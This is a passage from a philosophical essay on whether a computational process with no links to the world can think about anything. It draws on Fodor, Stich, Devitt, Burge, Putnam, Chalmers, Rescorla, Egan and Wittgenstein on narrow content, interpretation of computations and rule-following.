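- Content: there is a *narrow content*, which internal facts fix and which two internally identical thinkers would share whatever their surroundings.
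- Reference: a system with no outside links can have thoughts about particular outside things.

The claim about method doesn't imply the one about reference. An auditor can check that a company's ledger adds up without finding out whether any of the customers exist, but an invented ledger that adds up is still not a record of sales to real people. Similarly, a psychologist may explain a connected thinker and its isolated duplicate in the same way, even if only the connected one is thinking about Roberts. Fodor accepts the claim about method but rejects the one about reference for systems such as his baseball machine.

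The claim about method also does not imply the claim about content. Stephen Stich, Fodor's most persistent critic on this subject, thinks psychologists should ignore reference and do without content of any kind. The inference from narrow content to reference fails too, for reasons that are clearest in Fodor's later account of narrow content.

### One internal state in two places

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function, a rule that takes a set of surroundings as input and gives an ordinary, or wide, content as output, which can be true or false. Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011, first published in 1991) works through an example adapted from Putnam. In the south of a certain country, pots are typically made of aluminium. In the north, they are typically made of molybdenum, which northerners call "aluminium". A southerner and a northerner,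 both named Sam, are exact physical duplicates and know almost nothing about either metal. Each says, "Pots are typically made of aluminium."

Write *f* for the narrow content of the state they share. Then:

- *f*(south) = pots are typically made of aluminium
- *f*(north) = pots are typically made of molybdenum

The Sams have the same function in their heads, so to speak, but it yields different beliefs because they live in different places. If someone handed each of them a southern pot and each said "this is aluminium", the southerner would be right and the northerner wrong.

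Neither English sentence states what the Sams have in common, and some critics complained that narrow content cannot be expressed. Stich thinks this complaint is easy to answer. He puts brackets round a sentence and says that someone believes [pots are typically made of aluminium] if he either has that belief in the ordinary sense or is a physical duplicate of someone who does. A more serious oddity is that *f* by itself isn't true or false. Fodor concedes this, and even calls his proposal, in a certain sense, a "no content" account of narrow content.

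For an isolated process, it is hard to say what the input to *f* should be. "The house next door" picks out a house on most streets but none in the middle of a desert. Similarly, if a process has never had outside links, *f* may have no output for its surroundings, and the process would then have no belief about any metal. So the claim about content doesn't imply the claim about reference.

It is also unclear how to work out which function the process has. With the Sams, one starts from their ordinary beliefs and takes away what their surroundings contribute, but a process that was never connected has no ordinary beliefs about outside things to start from. Imagining it connected doesn't settle what it would be thinking about, because somebody might connect the same program to a sensor on a kettle or to one on a clock. Sam's eyes and nerves determine how the world would affect him if he moved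 north, whereas nothing in a sealed program determines how its inputs would be connected, unless it contains routines for handling particular kinds of input. Neither the endless chess player nor the Goldbach searcher needs such routines.

### Devitt on syntax and narrow meaning

In *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, Michael Devitt (1991) raises a related difficulty about what Fodor's "form" covers. He distinguishes a symbol's physical shape, such as a pattern of switches, from its *syntax*, which is its role among other symbols, for instance as a noun, and from its *narrow meaning*, which also includes its links to sensory input and perhaps to behavior. "Echidna" and "platypus" are both nouns with the same grammatical role. They differ in narrow meaning largely because echidna-like sights prompt one word and platypus-like sights prompt the other.

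Devitt charges that Fodor and many others conflate syntax with narrow meaning because they concentrate on steps from one thought to another, which computers model well. Anyone who believes "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" will tend to conclude that the match is off, and a law about this need only mention the pattern of the sentences. But syntax can't explain why a sensation leads to one thought rather than another, because syntax consists of relations among symbols and, on this picture, a sensation isn't a symbol.

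Fodor replies that the laws of psychology mention content, while the mechanisms that carry them out, at a lower level, respond only to syntax. He compares this to the rough law that tall parents have tall children, which works through genes, although genes aren't tall. Devitt accepts a version of this for reasoning but not for perception. He thinks a symbol denotes a woman called Maggie partly because of some relation to Maggie, which no arrangement of symbols can supply at any level.

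Devitt seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, and Fodor had already shown some unease on the point. In *States' rights*, a 1980 commentary on Fodor's article, Block and Bromberger asked why he had included meaning among the things mental processes can't respond to, when his arguments dealt only with truth and reference. Fodor answered, "I knew I'd get into trouble about meaning." He hoped that a symbol's role in inference, together with a theory of truth and reference, would serve every purpose people want meaning to serve, but he admitted he had no argument for this.

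The distinction matters more for an isolated process than for a person. A person's sensory nerves are inside the skin, so a meaning that depends on them still counts as internal. The isolated process has no senses and only moves from one internal state to another. On Devitt's account, its symbols therefore have syntax but no narrow meaning of the kind that separates "echidna" from "platypus". Philosophers who say that two internally identical thinkers share a narrow content usually have in mind thinkers with bodies.

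Another commentator on Fodor's article asked where the inside of a thinker begins. Someone with no hands could still want to wave, and someone with no eyes could perhaps still have visual experiences. Such cases make it tempting to keep moving the boundary inwards until the thinker becomes "a representing device" with no essential links to a physical world. Sloman and Chrisley's endless chess player is close to such a device. But each move inwards also removes some of the links that gave the symbols their narrow meaning.

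### Stich's alternative: no content at all

Stich would leave content out of psychology. On his *syntactic theory of the mind*, a psychologist matches brain states with abstract sentences so that the states cause one another in a pattern that mirrors the formal relations between the sentences. The psychologist then states all the laws in terms of that pattern, without reference to what the sentences mean.

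Stich thinks narrow content is too coarse to describe how a mind works. Suppose a trusted friend told both him and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that there was a fat cat in the room. They would acquire beliefs with the same ordinary content and so, he argues, with the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds could have given him that belief and couldn't have given it to her. If the mind is a machine driven by syntax, the laws that describe its workings have to distinguish the two states.

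The example also supports explaining behavior by content. If both of them wanted the cat out, both would open the door, and the obvious explanation mentions the belief they share. Egan (1989) argued more generally against Stich that theories based on content readily explain a large class of regularities in behavior that syntactic theories seem unable to capture. It also isn't clear that Stich's theory is as austere as it sounds. He calls his preferred kind of syntax "fat" because it includes a state's links to stimuli and behavior, and Devitt thinks those links make it narrow meaning under another name. An isolated process has no such links, so it has only what Stich calls "skinny" syntax.

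### Burge and the science of vision

Tyler Burge attacked the policy from the opposite side, arguing that psychologists don't follow it even when their theories are thoroughly computational. As *Individualism Computation and Perceptual Content* reports, his most striking example was David Marr's theory of vision, which describes how the visual system gets from patterns of light on the retina to a representation of edges and surfaces. Burge claimed that the theory classifies visual states partly by what they normally detect in the perceiver's environment. In a world with different optics, cracks might usually cause the same internal state that thin shadows usually cause here, and a vision scientist there would say that it represented cracks. Burge later went further, describing his view in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* as a framework that perceptual psychology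 had assumed all along without spelling it out.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that scientists classify things by their causal powers, which must be compared in the same circumstances. If you can lift a free-standing chair and he can't lift one nailed to the floor, that doesn't show that you are stronger. Likewise, the two perceivers' identical brains will do identical things if both perceivers are in the same world. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* defends a similar position on different grounds. It argues that the content a computational theory assigns to a state plays no role in determining which state it is, so such theories concern only what is inside the thinker, whatever content turns out to be.

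Much of this dispute seems to depend on what one wants to explain. One can explain the order in which visual states follow one another without mentioning shadows or cracks, but explaining why the visual system is good enough to keep animals from walking into things requires mentioning those things. The dissertation *Individualism and the Cognitive Sciences* argues that even the theory behind SHRDLU assumes a substantial notion of success or failure, which makes the program an odd example for solipsists to use. That is plausible, since putting a pyramid on a block is an achievement in a way that changing some stored numbers isn't. But Winograd decided what counted as success, and an isolated process has no outside task at which it could do well or badly.

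Fodor eventually gave up narrow content. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he argued that psychological laws can be stated in terms of ordinary content, because internal form and ordinary content nearly always correspond in the actual world. There is no XYZ for people to mistake for water, and cases like that of Oedipus are accidents that can be treated as exceptions to a law. (More recently, Figdor has argued that a computational model can even allow ordinary content to have effects of its own, which most writers on the subject had ruled out.) Fodor's change of view weakens the case for thought in an isolated process, because form and content correspond in people as a result of living among the things they think about, and an isolated process would have nothing to maintain that correspondence.

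### What the policy lets one say about an isolated process

A psychologist who follows the policy could still explain why the endless chess player dropped one line of search and took up another, predict its next state, or find the fault that makes it lose track of a stored position. She would give the same explanations whether somebody had just unplugged the program or random copying errors had assembled it.

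She might get a little further with the Goldbach searcher. Block and Bromberger pointed out that arithmetic is a hard case for the view that mental processes have no access to truth, since we don't seem to need to look at the world to know that 7 and 5 make 12. Fodor replied that a process can respond to a truth through its form wherever some formal property always accompanies that kind of truth. He thought this happens in logic, but he found the general problem very hard. A searcher with sound rules would then accept only true statements without any contact with the outside world, provided that its symbols are about numbers.

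The policy doesn't settle that last point, or whether the chess program is thinking about chess. When the psychologist says that the program "moved its king", "king" is her label for a piece of data with a certain role. She may be right that the program is thinking about a king, but her explanation doesn't depend on it. Fodor himself pointed out that a program running exactly the same way might be simulating a war.

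## How far internal structure fixes what a program is about

The war example comes from Fodor's 1978 paper on procedural semantics, the view that a sentence's meaning is the procedure a computer translates it into. At Georges Rey's suggestion, Fodor imagined one machine simulating the Six-Day War of 1967 and another simulating a game of chess. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) quotes him as saying that the two machines' internal careers would be "identical, step by step". If that is possible, the procedure alone doesn't determine whether it is about bishops or tanks. Other writers have hoped that a rich enough set of internal connections would give symbols at least some meaning. An isolated process has only internal connections, so whether its symbols mean anything depends largely on whether those writers are right.

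### Meaning as a symbol's role

*Conceptual role semantics* is the theory that a symbol gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and other processing. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommended it as the best theory of meaning for psychologists. He wanted to explain, among other things, why "cat" has a meaning and "glurg" has none. The theory's answer is roughly that people who think there is a cat in the room conclude that there is an animal in it, and perhaps act on that belief, whereas nobody concludes anything from there being a glurg.

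The theory works best for logical words. Someone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers either half from the whole, is using "and" to mean *and*. These inferences seem to be all there is to know about the word.

Block proposed that meaning has two factors, a role inside the head and a relation between symbols and outside things. He included the second because two people whose thoughts play the same role may be thinking about different things, as the two Sams are. An isolated process could have only the first factor, so even a theory that counts internal role as part of meaning gives it only incomplete meaning.

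Sloman's 1985 version concerns what a set of statements rules out. A *model* of some axioms is any collection of things that makes them all true, given a choice of which things the words stand for. Axioms for geometry rule out most candidates for what "point" and "line" could stand for, and to that extent they define the words implicitly, without stating what a point is. David Hilbert, who published a famous set of such axioms in 1899, reportedly said that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer mugs.

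Suppose we adopt three axioms: there are exactly three points, each line contains exactly two of them, and any two points share exactly one line. The corners and sides of a triangle are a model of these axioms. So are three friends and their three tandem bicycles, if each pair of friends owns one tandem and we treat the friends as points and the tandems as lines. Three friends who share a single minibus are not a model, because their one line would contain three points. The axioms therefore exclude some interpretations, but they fit the triangle and the cyclists equally well.

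Sloman thinks that a program's data structures and procedures can limit what its symbols are about, as axioms limit their possible models. He compares this with a person blind from birth, who can mean much the same by colour words as sighted people do, because so much of their meaning lies in connections with "surface", "edge" and "pattern". The comparison is less helpful for an isolated process, because the blind person has touched surfaces and edges. Her colour words connect with words she learned in other ways, while every term in the isolated process gets its meaning from terms that themselves depend on other terms. Sloman acknowledges that the constraints may leave more than one model. How far they fix what the program is about depends on how many models remain and how different those models are.

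### The same processing under several readings

In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) describes a very simple machine. It is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape, and it doubles the number of strokes it finds there. It seems to compute 2*n*, but strokes aren't numbers, and textbooks pair the two in different ways. Some use *n* strokes for the number *n*. Others use *n* + 1 strokes, which leaves a visible mark for zero, and some of these use the extra stroke only for inputs. If the machine starts with four strokes and ends with eight, the three conventions give these results:

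| Convention | Number put in | Number that comes out | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* strokes stand for *n* | 4 | 8 | 2*n* |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* | 3 | 7 | 2*n* + 1 |
| *n* + 1 strokes for inputs, *n* for outputs | 3 | 8 | 2*n* + 2 |

The machine does exactly the same thing in each row. It is hard to see what could make one row the correct one if the machine ran forever in a sealed room, doubling one string after another.

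Rescorla also constructs far stranger pairings. In one, every statement of arithmetic has a code number, and some of these statements are provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms. If the system is consistent, no program can correctly determine for every code number whether its statement is provable. Rescorla pairs the strings of strokes of even length, in order, with the numbers of the provable statements, and the strings of odd length with the remaining numbers. A machine that checks only whether a string's length is even will then always give the right answer, including on whether Goldbach's conjecture is provable in the system. This does not help mathematicians, because they would need to know which statements are provable before they could translate a question into strokes.

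The pairing does the computing that the machine is supposed to do. Rescorla therefore requires the pairing itself to be computable. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, similarly requires the system to do the computing rather than the interpretation. His example is an adding machine that someone tries to read as a multiplying machine. It displays "4" for 2 and 2 and also for 1 and 3, but the products are 4 and 3. A user could get the products only by ignoring the display and multiplying for herself. Cummins admits that he can't define the condition exactly. He doesn't want to disqualify an adding machine that works in base three, though many people would find reading its display as hard as doing the sum themselves.

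Every version of the condition excludes the machine that only checks for even lengths, but none excludes any row of the table, because subtracting one from a count of strokes is too easy to be cheating. So the condition still allows 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 and 2*n* + 2.

In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), Rescorla argues that what a machine computes sometimes depends on more than its causal organisation. In his best-known example, as Rapaport reports it, two computers run the same short procedure for finding a greatest common divisor, but one uses base ten and the other base thirteen. Given "115" and "20", the base-ten computer prints "5", which is correct. In base thirteen, those numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. If the base-thirteen computer handles the digits in the same way, it also prints "5", which is wrong. Rescorla concludes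 that only the base-ten computer runs the program for finding greatest common divisors.

This example is weaker evidence than the stroke machine against the view that internal structure fixes what a program is about. The procedure starts by dividing the larger number by the smaller and keeping the remainder. The remainder for "115" and "20" is "15" in base ten but "5" in base thirteen, so an engineer who saw the computer write "15" would have good reason to say that it works in base ten and that its users are misreading it. Cummins would probably agree. He points out that people call a display scrambled when its wires are crossed, which makes sense only if the display's states have a meaning in the system apart from what the numerals mean to users.

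So the program's structure gives us a reason to read its numerals in base ten rather than base thirteen, but no reason to take them as standing for numbers rather than lengths. If one rope is 115 centimetres long and another is 20, the same steps will find the longest rod that fits a whole number of times into each, which is 5 centimetres long.

### Swapping true and false

The most thorough exchange of meanings swaps "true" and "false". Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* discusses a circuit, taken from Mark Sprevak, that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false", the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If the meanings are swapped, it computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input.

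Sloman noticed that if "true" is swapped with "false", "and" with "or", and "if" with "unless" everywhere in the interpretation of a computer, its formal operations fit the new reading as well as the old one. The manual defines 1 as true, but the computer's processing would be the same if the manual defined 1 as false.

Conceptual roles don't obviously help, even for "and", which was the theory's best case. The rules for "and" concern statements that somebody accepts. If we suppose that the machine *rejects* the statements it seems to accept, the same moves follow the correct rules for "or". Someone who rejects both "it is cold" and "it is wet" should reject "it is cold or wet", and someone who rejects the combined statement should reject each half.

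Sloman suggests some ways to break the tie. A system might check its stored statements and discard those that fail, so that "true" would label the ones that survive. But a system can also keep statements because they are false, as a fact-checker does when compiling a list of hoaxes. A better suggestion is that true beliefs are generally the ones that help a system plan how to satisfy its desires. A hungry animal that acts on false beliefs about where the food is will tend to stay hungry. The Goldbach searcher has nothing like hunger, so when it stops at a formula, someone who uses the swapped reading can still describe it as having refuted something.

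The chess and war example is less extreme, because nobody has to reverse the meaning of "true", and some real cases come close to it. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. He also tells an anecdote in which the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecule. De Bruijn thought they were discussing lattices, a kind of mathematical structure, and told them the solution in those terms, which they understood as chemistry.

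The war reading must pass a test that the chess reading doesn't. Cummins holds that a program represents something only so far as it succeeds in simulating it. In his example, a programmer says that some data represent the opponent's hand at bridge, but if the program fails, she should say only that she *meant* them to. Most chess games would simulate the Six-Day War very badly, since the positions wouldn't match what the armies did. But Fodor needs only one game that fits, and Cummins accepts that a program that simulates one thing well will also simulate others.

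### Newman's objection and Putnam's shuffle

In 1928, Max Newman raised a general objection to relying on structure. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what the things or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that if we know only this structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are.

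Suppose someone knows only that there are three things and a relation that puts them in order. Take a kettle, a cup and a clock. A relation, in the sense used in logic, is just a set of pairs, and this set will do:

{(kettle, cup), (cup, clock), (kettle, clock)}

A relation can put a kettle before a cup and the cup before a clock, whether or not they stand in that order on any shelf. Any three objects can be ordered in six ways, so saying that some relation orders them adds nothing to saying that there are three of them. The same is true of a very complicated relation among a million things. Newman made this argument against Russell, who agreed in a letter to him.

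Specifying the relation, for instance "is heavier than", avoids the objection. There may then be only one correct order, and finding it requires scales. People can specify the relation because they have lifted kettles and cups. An isolated process can add a symbol for "heavier", but the same question then arises about that symbol.

In the permutation argument of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam starts with a language whose words already have meanings and changes all the meanings at once. Suppose that *a* names the kettle, *b* the cup and *c* the clock, and that "hot" is true only of the kettle. If *a* is changed to name the cup, *b* the clock and *c* the kettle, and "hot" is changed to be true only of the cup, then "*a* is hot" is still true and "*b* is hot" is still false.

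In general, let π be any shuffle of the objects, so that π(*x*) is the object that takes the place of *x*. A name that stood for *x* now stands for π(*x*), and a word that was true of *x* is now true of π(*x*). Then:

"*a* is *F*" is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one.

The same method works for relations such as "heavier than" and for sentences with "all" and "some", so no sentence changes its truth value. In his own example, Putnam reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before.

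The permutation argument partly answers John McCarthy, who doubted that any long text could be about both prime numbers and apple trees. He was probably right that nobody will find two such readings by luck, but the argument shows how to construct a second reading from a first. It works only if we already have one reading and enough objects to fill every place in it, so a text that requires infinitely many numbers can't be about the trees in one orchard.

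### Natural readings and "just more theory"

Most people will find it silly to say that "cat" means cherries. David Lewis defended this feeling in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), developing a suggestion by Gary Merrill. He held that some groupings of things are more natural than others, and that this is a fact about the world and not about our interests. Electrons, for instance, are alike in a way that electrons and teacups aren't. On his view, if two readings fit a theory equally well, the correct one assigns more natural groupings to the theory's words.

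Putnam had already objected that any proposal of this kind is "just more theory". If a philosopher says that words refer to natural groupings, or to whatever causes people to use them, this only adds a few sentences to what we already accept. The shuffle will reinterpret "natural", "cause" and "refer" along with everything else, so the new sentences will be true on the shuffled reading and can't exclude it.

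Lewis pointed out the mistake in this reply. He was saying that the right interpretation has to assign natural groupings to words, not just make the sentence "words refer to natural groupings" true. Similarly, reinterpreting the word "salt" in a recipe doesn't change how the soup tastes. Lewis seems clearly right about this, but his point shows only that a condition of this kind could rule out the shuffled readings, not that his own condition is the correct one.

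If Lewis is right, an isolated process could think about the world without receiving any signals from it, because its symbols would tend to refer to natural groupings. But this would help only with kinds of thing, not particular objects, since no kettle is more natural than another of the same make. In the earlier examples, naturalness presumably disfavors the pairing that makes an even-length check decide provability, but it doesn't obviously favor "and" over "or", or one textbook's way of writing zero over another's.

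### Whether a rock runs the program

If interpretations are so easy to find, perhaps every object runs every program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system (one exposed to outside influences) realises every *finite automaton*. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next.

Suppose the automaton simply alternates between two states, A and B. We can call a rock's exact physical condition at each of seven successive minutes *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*₇. No two conditions are quite the same, since the rock is always warming or cooling a little. If we define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃ or *r*₅ or *r*₇" and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄ or *r*₆", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton should.

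John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. This is a stronger claim than that a computer could simulate the wall. Searle (2002) accepts that computers can simulate brains, as they can weather systems or the New York stock market, but asks whether brain processes are themselves computations. According to Schweizer, anyone who thinks that having a mind is a matter of running the right program seems committed to saying that a bucket of water or a microwave oven has the same cognitive attributes as a person. The endless chess player would likewise be no better able to think about chess than a stone.

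David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). He mainly objects that Putnam matches the rock only with what the automaton happened to do. To run a program, a system must also be able to go to the right next state from any other state it might have been in. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, includes this requirement in his definition, so that for every state in the program's description, and every input, the system would have to go to the state that the description specifies. If the sun had come out in the third minute, the rock would have been in some condition that isn't on Putnam's list, and his definitions don't determine what should have happened next. A real chess program, by contrast, has a procedure for positions that never come up.

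Chalmers found that every statement about what an automaton without inputs would have done from another starting state can be true of an object that doesn't resemble the automaton. An isolated process is an automaton of this kind. The object needs only a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of new states, and a dial, meaning any part that can be in one of several positions and stays there. Each dial position is matched to a different starting state, and the clock's states at that position are labelled with the sequence the automaton would follow from there. A rock probably has parts that could serve as a clock and a dial.

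His solution was to treat a program's state as a set of parts rather than an undivided whole. A chess program has a stored position with an entry for each square, a record of whose turn it is and much else, and each part changes in a way that depends on particular other parts. To run the program, an object needs a separate physical part for each of these, connected in the same way. *Implementation as Resemblance* takes the related view that a computer's architecture is partly causal and spatial rather than purely mathematical.

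A small calculation shows how much this excludes. Suppose a machine has ten switches, each either up or down, and a rule that gives the next arrangement for every present one. Ten switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. Suppose another object also has ten two-position parts, but its rule is random. For a given labelling of its parts, the chance that its rule matches the machine's is 1 in 1,024¹⁰²⁴. There are about 3.7 billion ways to label the parts, but even if we try them all, the chance of a match is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Chess programs have far more than ten parts. Real objects don't behave at random, so the figure shouldn't be taken too literally, but it is enough to make the rock a very poor candidate.

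### Why complexity helps only so much

The switches seem to show that a second reading is almost impossible to find, while the permutation argument shows how to make as many as one likes. Both results are right, because they concern different kinds of match. Each rule in a program is another chance for it to fail to match an unrelated object, such as the rock, so as the program grows, a match soon becomes too unlikely to believe. The permutation argument starts with a reading that works and systematically replaces everything in it, so the new reading is just as accurate however large the program gets.

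Suppose a traveller finds a long description of an unknown town, with directions such as "turn left at the church". If she takes "left" to mean right and "right" to mean left throughout, the description fits a mirror image of the town equally well. Another ten thousand streets wouldn't help her, because the same exchange would work for all of them. What would help is to walk to the church and look, or to be told which hand the writer called the left one. (McCarthy's point about codes concerns only accidental matches, like the one with the rock.)

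Added structure can also separate symbols that used to be interchangeable. If three objects stand in a circle and each points to the next, all three play the same role. If one arrow is removed, there is a first, a middle and a last. Similarly, if a program treats its two truth values differently, swapping them changes its processing. But distinguishing the symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. The middle object could be a cup or a clock, and Newman's three objects already had distinct places in their order.

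Cummins thinks that looking at what a system uses its states for doesn't help us choose between readings, because the use is itself further processing and has alternative readings too. He thinks evolution wouldn't help either, since selection acts on a physical structure that is the same on every reading. On this view, a robot that "thinks" it is doing arithmetic will pick up rubbish just as well as one that "thinks" about rubbish, provided that the two readings have the same form. This is surprising when the robot is holding rubbish, and people who think links to the outside world matter will reply that its contact with the rubbish settles which reading is right. That reply isn't available for an isolated process, which has no such contact.

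### What stays the same in every environment

Frances Egan thinks that structure fixes one kind of content, which she calls mathematical. Marr's theory of vision includes an early stage that slightly blurs the pattern of light on the retina, then picks out places where brightness changes sharply. This stage computes a particular mathematical function from one set of numbers to another. Egan holds that the mechanism would compute the same function anywhere, even if light behaved differently or the mechanism were part of an ear. Its content about edges or shadows depends on where it is, and she treats that content as a gloss that scientists add to connect the mathematics with the animal's life.

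This view of an isolated process is attractive because isolation removes only the gloss. A copy of Marr's filter running on random numbers in a closed box still computes the same function, though it detects no edges.

Rescorla's stroke machine is a problem for Egan's view. The machine would compute the same function on another planet, but a different one if its strokes were read by another textbook. So it computes "the same function in every environment" only if we first fix how its states pair with numbers, and nothing in the machine seems to fix that. Egan could reply that the three functions are closely related and that any of them describes the machine correctly. That is reasonable, but it makes the content less definite than "it computes 2*n*" suggests.

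Dewhurst draws a more modest conclusion. He holds that a computing system is a mechanism that handles digits, where a digit is a type of physical state that the mechanism always treats the same way. On this view, the circuit with the 5-volt output computes neither "and" nor "or" until somebody labels its states. Two machines with the same internal processing perform the same computation even if one plays chess and the other predicts share prices. He says that what the digits represent depends on an outside observer.

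*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) takes the doubt further and argues that no physical thing can objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone. The examples with strokes and voltages don't establish a claim that strong. They show that several rules fit the same processing equally well, but also that most rules don't fit it at all. The stroke machine doesn't compute *n*² on any of the textbook pairings, and this is true whether or not anyone has ever looked inside it.

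## Rules, communities and shared practice

Even if only one rule fitted everything a machine did, the machine might not be following that rule. A dropped stone fits Galileo's law of falling bodies but doesn't follow it, because the stone can't make a mistake. If it fell too slowly, physicists would suspect air resistance or an error in the law. Someone who uses the concept *dog* can make a mistake, such as applying it to a fox at dusk. If everything she called a dog counted as one, we would learn nothing about an animal from her calling it a dog. So a thinker with concepts seems to need a standard that its own responses can fail to meet, and many philosophers have thought that this standard must come from other people.

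### Fitting a rule and following one

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on the order "+2". After 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and he sincerely believes he is going on as before. The teacher can point to the earlier examples, but they also fit the rule the pupil took them to mean, "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000". A second rule for interpreting the first won't help, because he can misread that one too.

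Wittgenstein concludes that following a rule can't always involve interpreting it. At some point people simply act. Walkers go the way a signpost points because they have been trained to and because signposts have a regular use. Obeying a rule is, for him, a practice, and thinking that one is obeying it isn't the same as obeying it. If they were the same, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and the word "right" would have no use.

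If the endless chess player's list of legal moves lets kings move two squares, nothing in the program will show a mistake, because the program treats every move on the list as legal.

Raleigh's *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* shows that Wittgenstein was already considering in the early 1930s whether machinery could supply its own standard of correctness. His example was a pianola, in which holes in a paper roll make the hammers strike. A hole can't simply mean whatever sound it produces, because when a pianola in bad condition hisses and bangs, nobody thinks the hole means a hiss. If the hole means whatever a pianola *in good condition* would play, we first have to know what good condition is, which the machinery was supposed to tell us. An engineer could no doubt spot a torn bellows without knowing the tune, but she already knows what people build pianolas for,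 and she didn't learn that by looking inside one.

### A calculating machine that arose by accident

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, published posthumously in 1956, Wittgenstein asks, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagines a machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its keys or an animal walks over them. He responds that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in *mufti*", meaning in civilian clothes. Their use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning and makes the game played with them into mathematics. For example, a grocer with 25 boxes of 20 eggs uses "500" to decide how many customers she can serve.

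The example combines two accidents, the machine's origin and its input, which may not matter equally. If a cat walking over an ordinary pocket calculator happened to enter 25 × 20 and 500 appeared, most people would say that the calculator had multiplied the numbers, even though nobody wanted the answer. And if the grocer found the accidental machine and used it for a year to price eggs, it would be perverse to deny that it calculated just because it came about by accident. The signs seem to need a use in somebody's life. The machine needn't be the one that uses them, since a pocket calculator doesn't use its own results.

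The remark can therefore be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, a sealed Goldbach searcher written by a mathematician works with mathematical signs, because people elsewhere use those signs to count things, but one assembled by random copying errors does not. On the strict reading, a searcher must itself use the signs outside mathematics, and neither of these does.

Wittgenstein also imagines a human calculating machine, a person trained to read through Bertrand Russell's proofs, nodding at each correct step and shaking his head at each mistake, who is otherwise "perfectly imbecile". A Lean checker does much the same job. Mathematicians rely on it to check each step, but they have to judge for themselves whether the theorem is the one they meant, as Karazoupis's mislabelled version of Goldbach's conjecture showed.

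The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* notes that his later work on mathematics drew both interest and anger from logicians. One difficulty with his remark that mathematical signs must also be used "in mufti", outside mathematics, is that much pure mathematics has no obvious use of that kind. He could answer that "two" and "number" have everyday uses even when a particular theorem has none. The remark is harder to reconcile with another of his views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Philosophy of Mathematics*, he held until at least 1944 that mathematical truth is non-referential and "purely syntactical". That view would suit an isolated program well, since it has little besides syntax, but the remark about mufti adds a condition that the program doesn't obviously meet.

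Schroeder (2015), in *Mathematics and Forms of Life*, offers a reading that brings the two views closer together. Mathematics is part of how people live, and even if its rules refer to nothing, people still have to live by them. To imagine a radically different arithmetic, we therefore have to imagine people who behave very oddly, or a world where objects appear and vanish without explanation.

In another of the *Remarks*, a god creates a country that exists for only two minutes and exactly copies a part of England. One inhabitant is doing what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether this two-minute man is calculating, and suggests that with a different past and future we might call the same movements something else. He has a similar doubt about apparent chess moves in a tribe that has no games. He doesn't argue that the two-minute man isn't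 calculating, but if the man is a doubtful case even with a whole community around him, a process that was never connected to anything is more doubtful.

### Wittgenstein, Turing and thinking machines

Several scholars think it is too simple to read these remarks as making Wittgenstein an opponent of artificial intelligence. He wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, thinks the remark captures Turing's 1936 argument, which starts from a person calculating by fixed rules and introduces the machine only as a summary of what that person does.

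Wittgenstein added that one could express Turing's point through games, and he described one in which the player gets stuck. The game uses a numbered list of rules, each of which produces an endless row of digits. A new rule copies the first digit from rule 1's row, the second digit from rule 2's row, and so on. If the new rule is itself number 10 on the list, its instruction for the tenth digit amounts to "do the same as you are doing", which leaves the player with no move. A rule can seem complete without determining what to do, and people may only discover this when they try to use it.

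Turing attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures in 1939. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, argues that the two men learned from each other, though biographers have often treated them as enemies. She traces a famous passage of the *Investigations* to discussions they had with a friend in 1937. The passage describes the feeling that a machine already contains all its future movements, as if its parts couldn't bend or melt. Floyd reads it as a warning against misusing Turing's idea by imagining that logic runs by itself, apart from people who write things down and make demands of one another, rather than as an attack on functionalism, as readers since Putnam and Kripke have taken it. Her reading still counts against the sealed Goldbach searcher, because people are especially inclined to imagine this about a proof search in a closed box.

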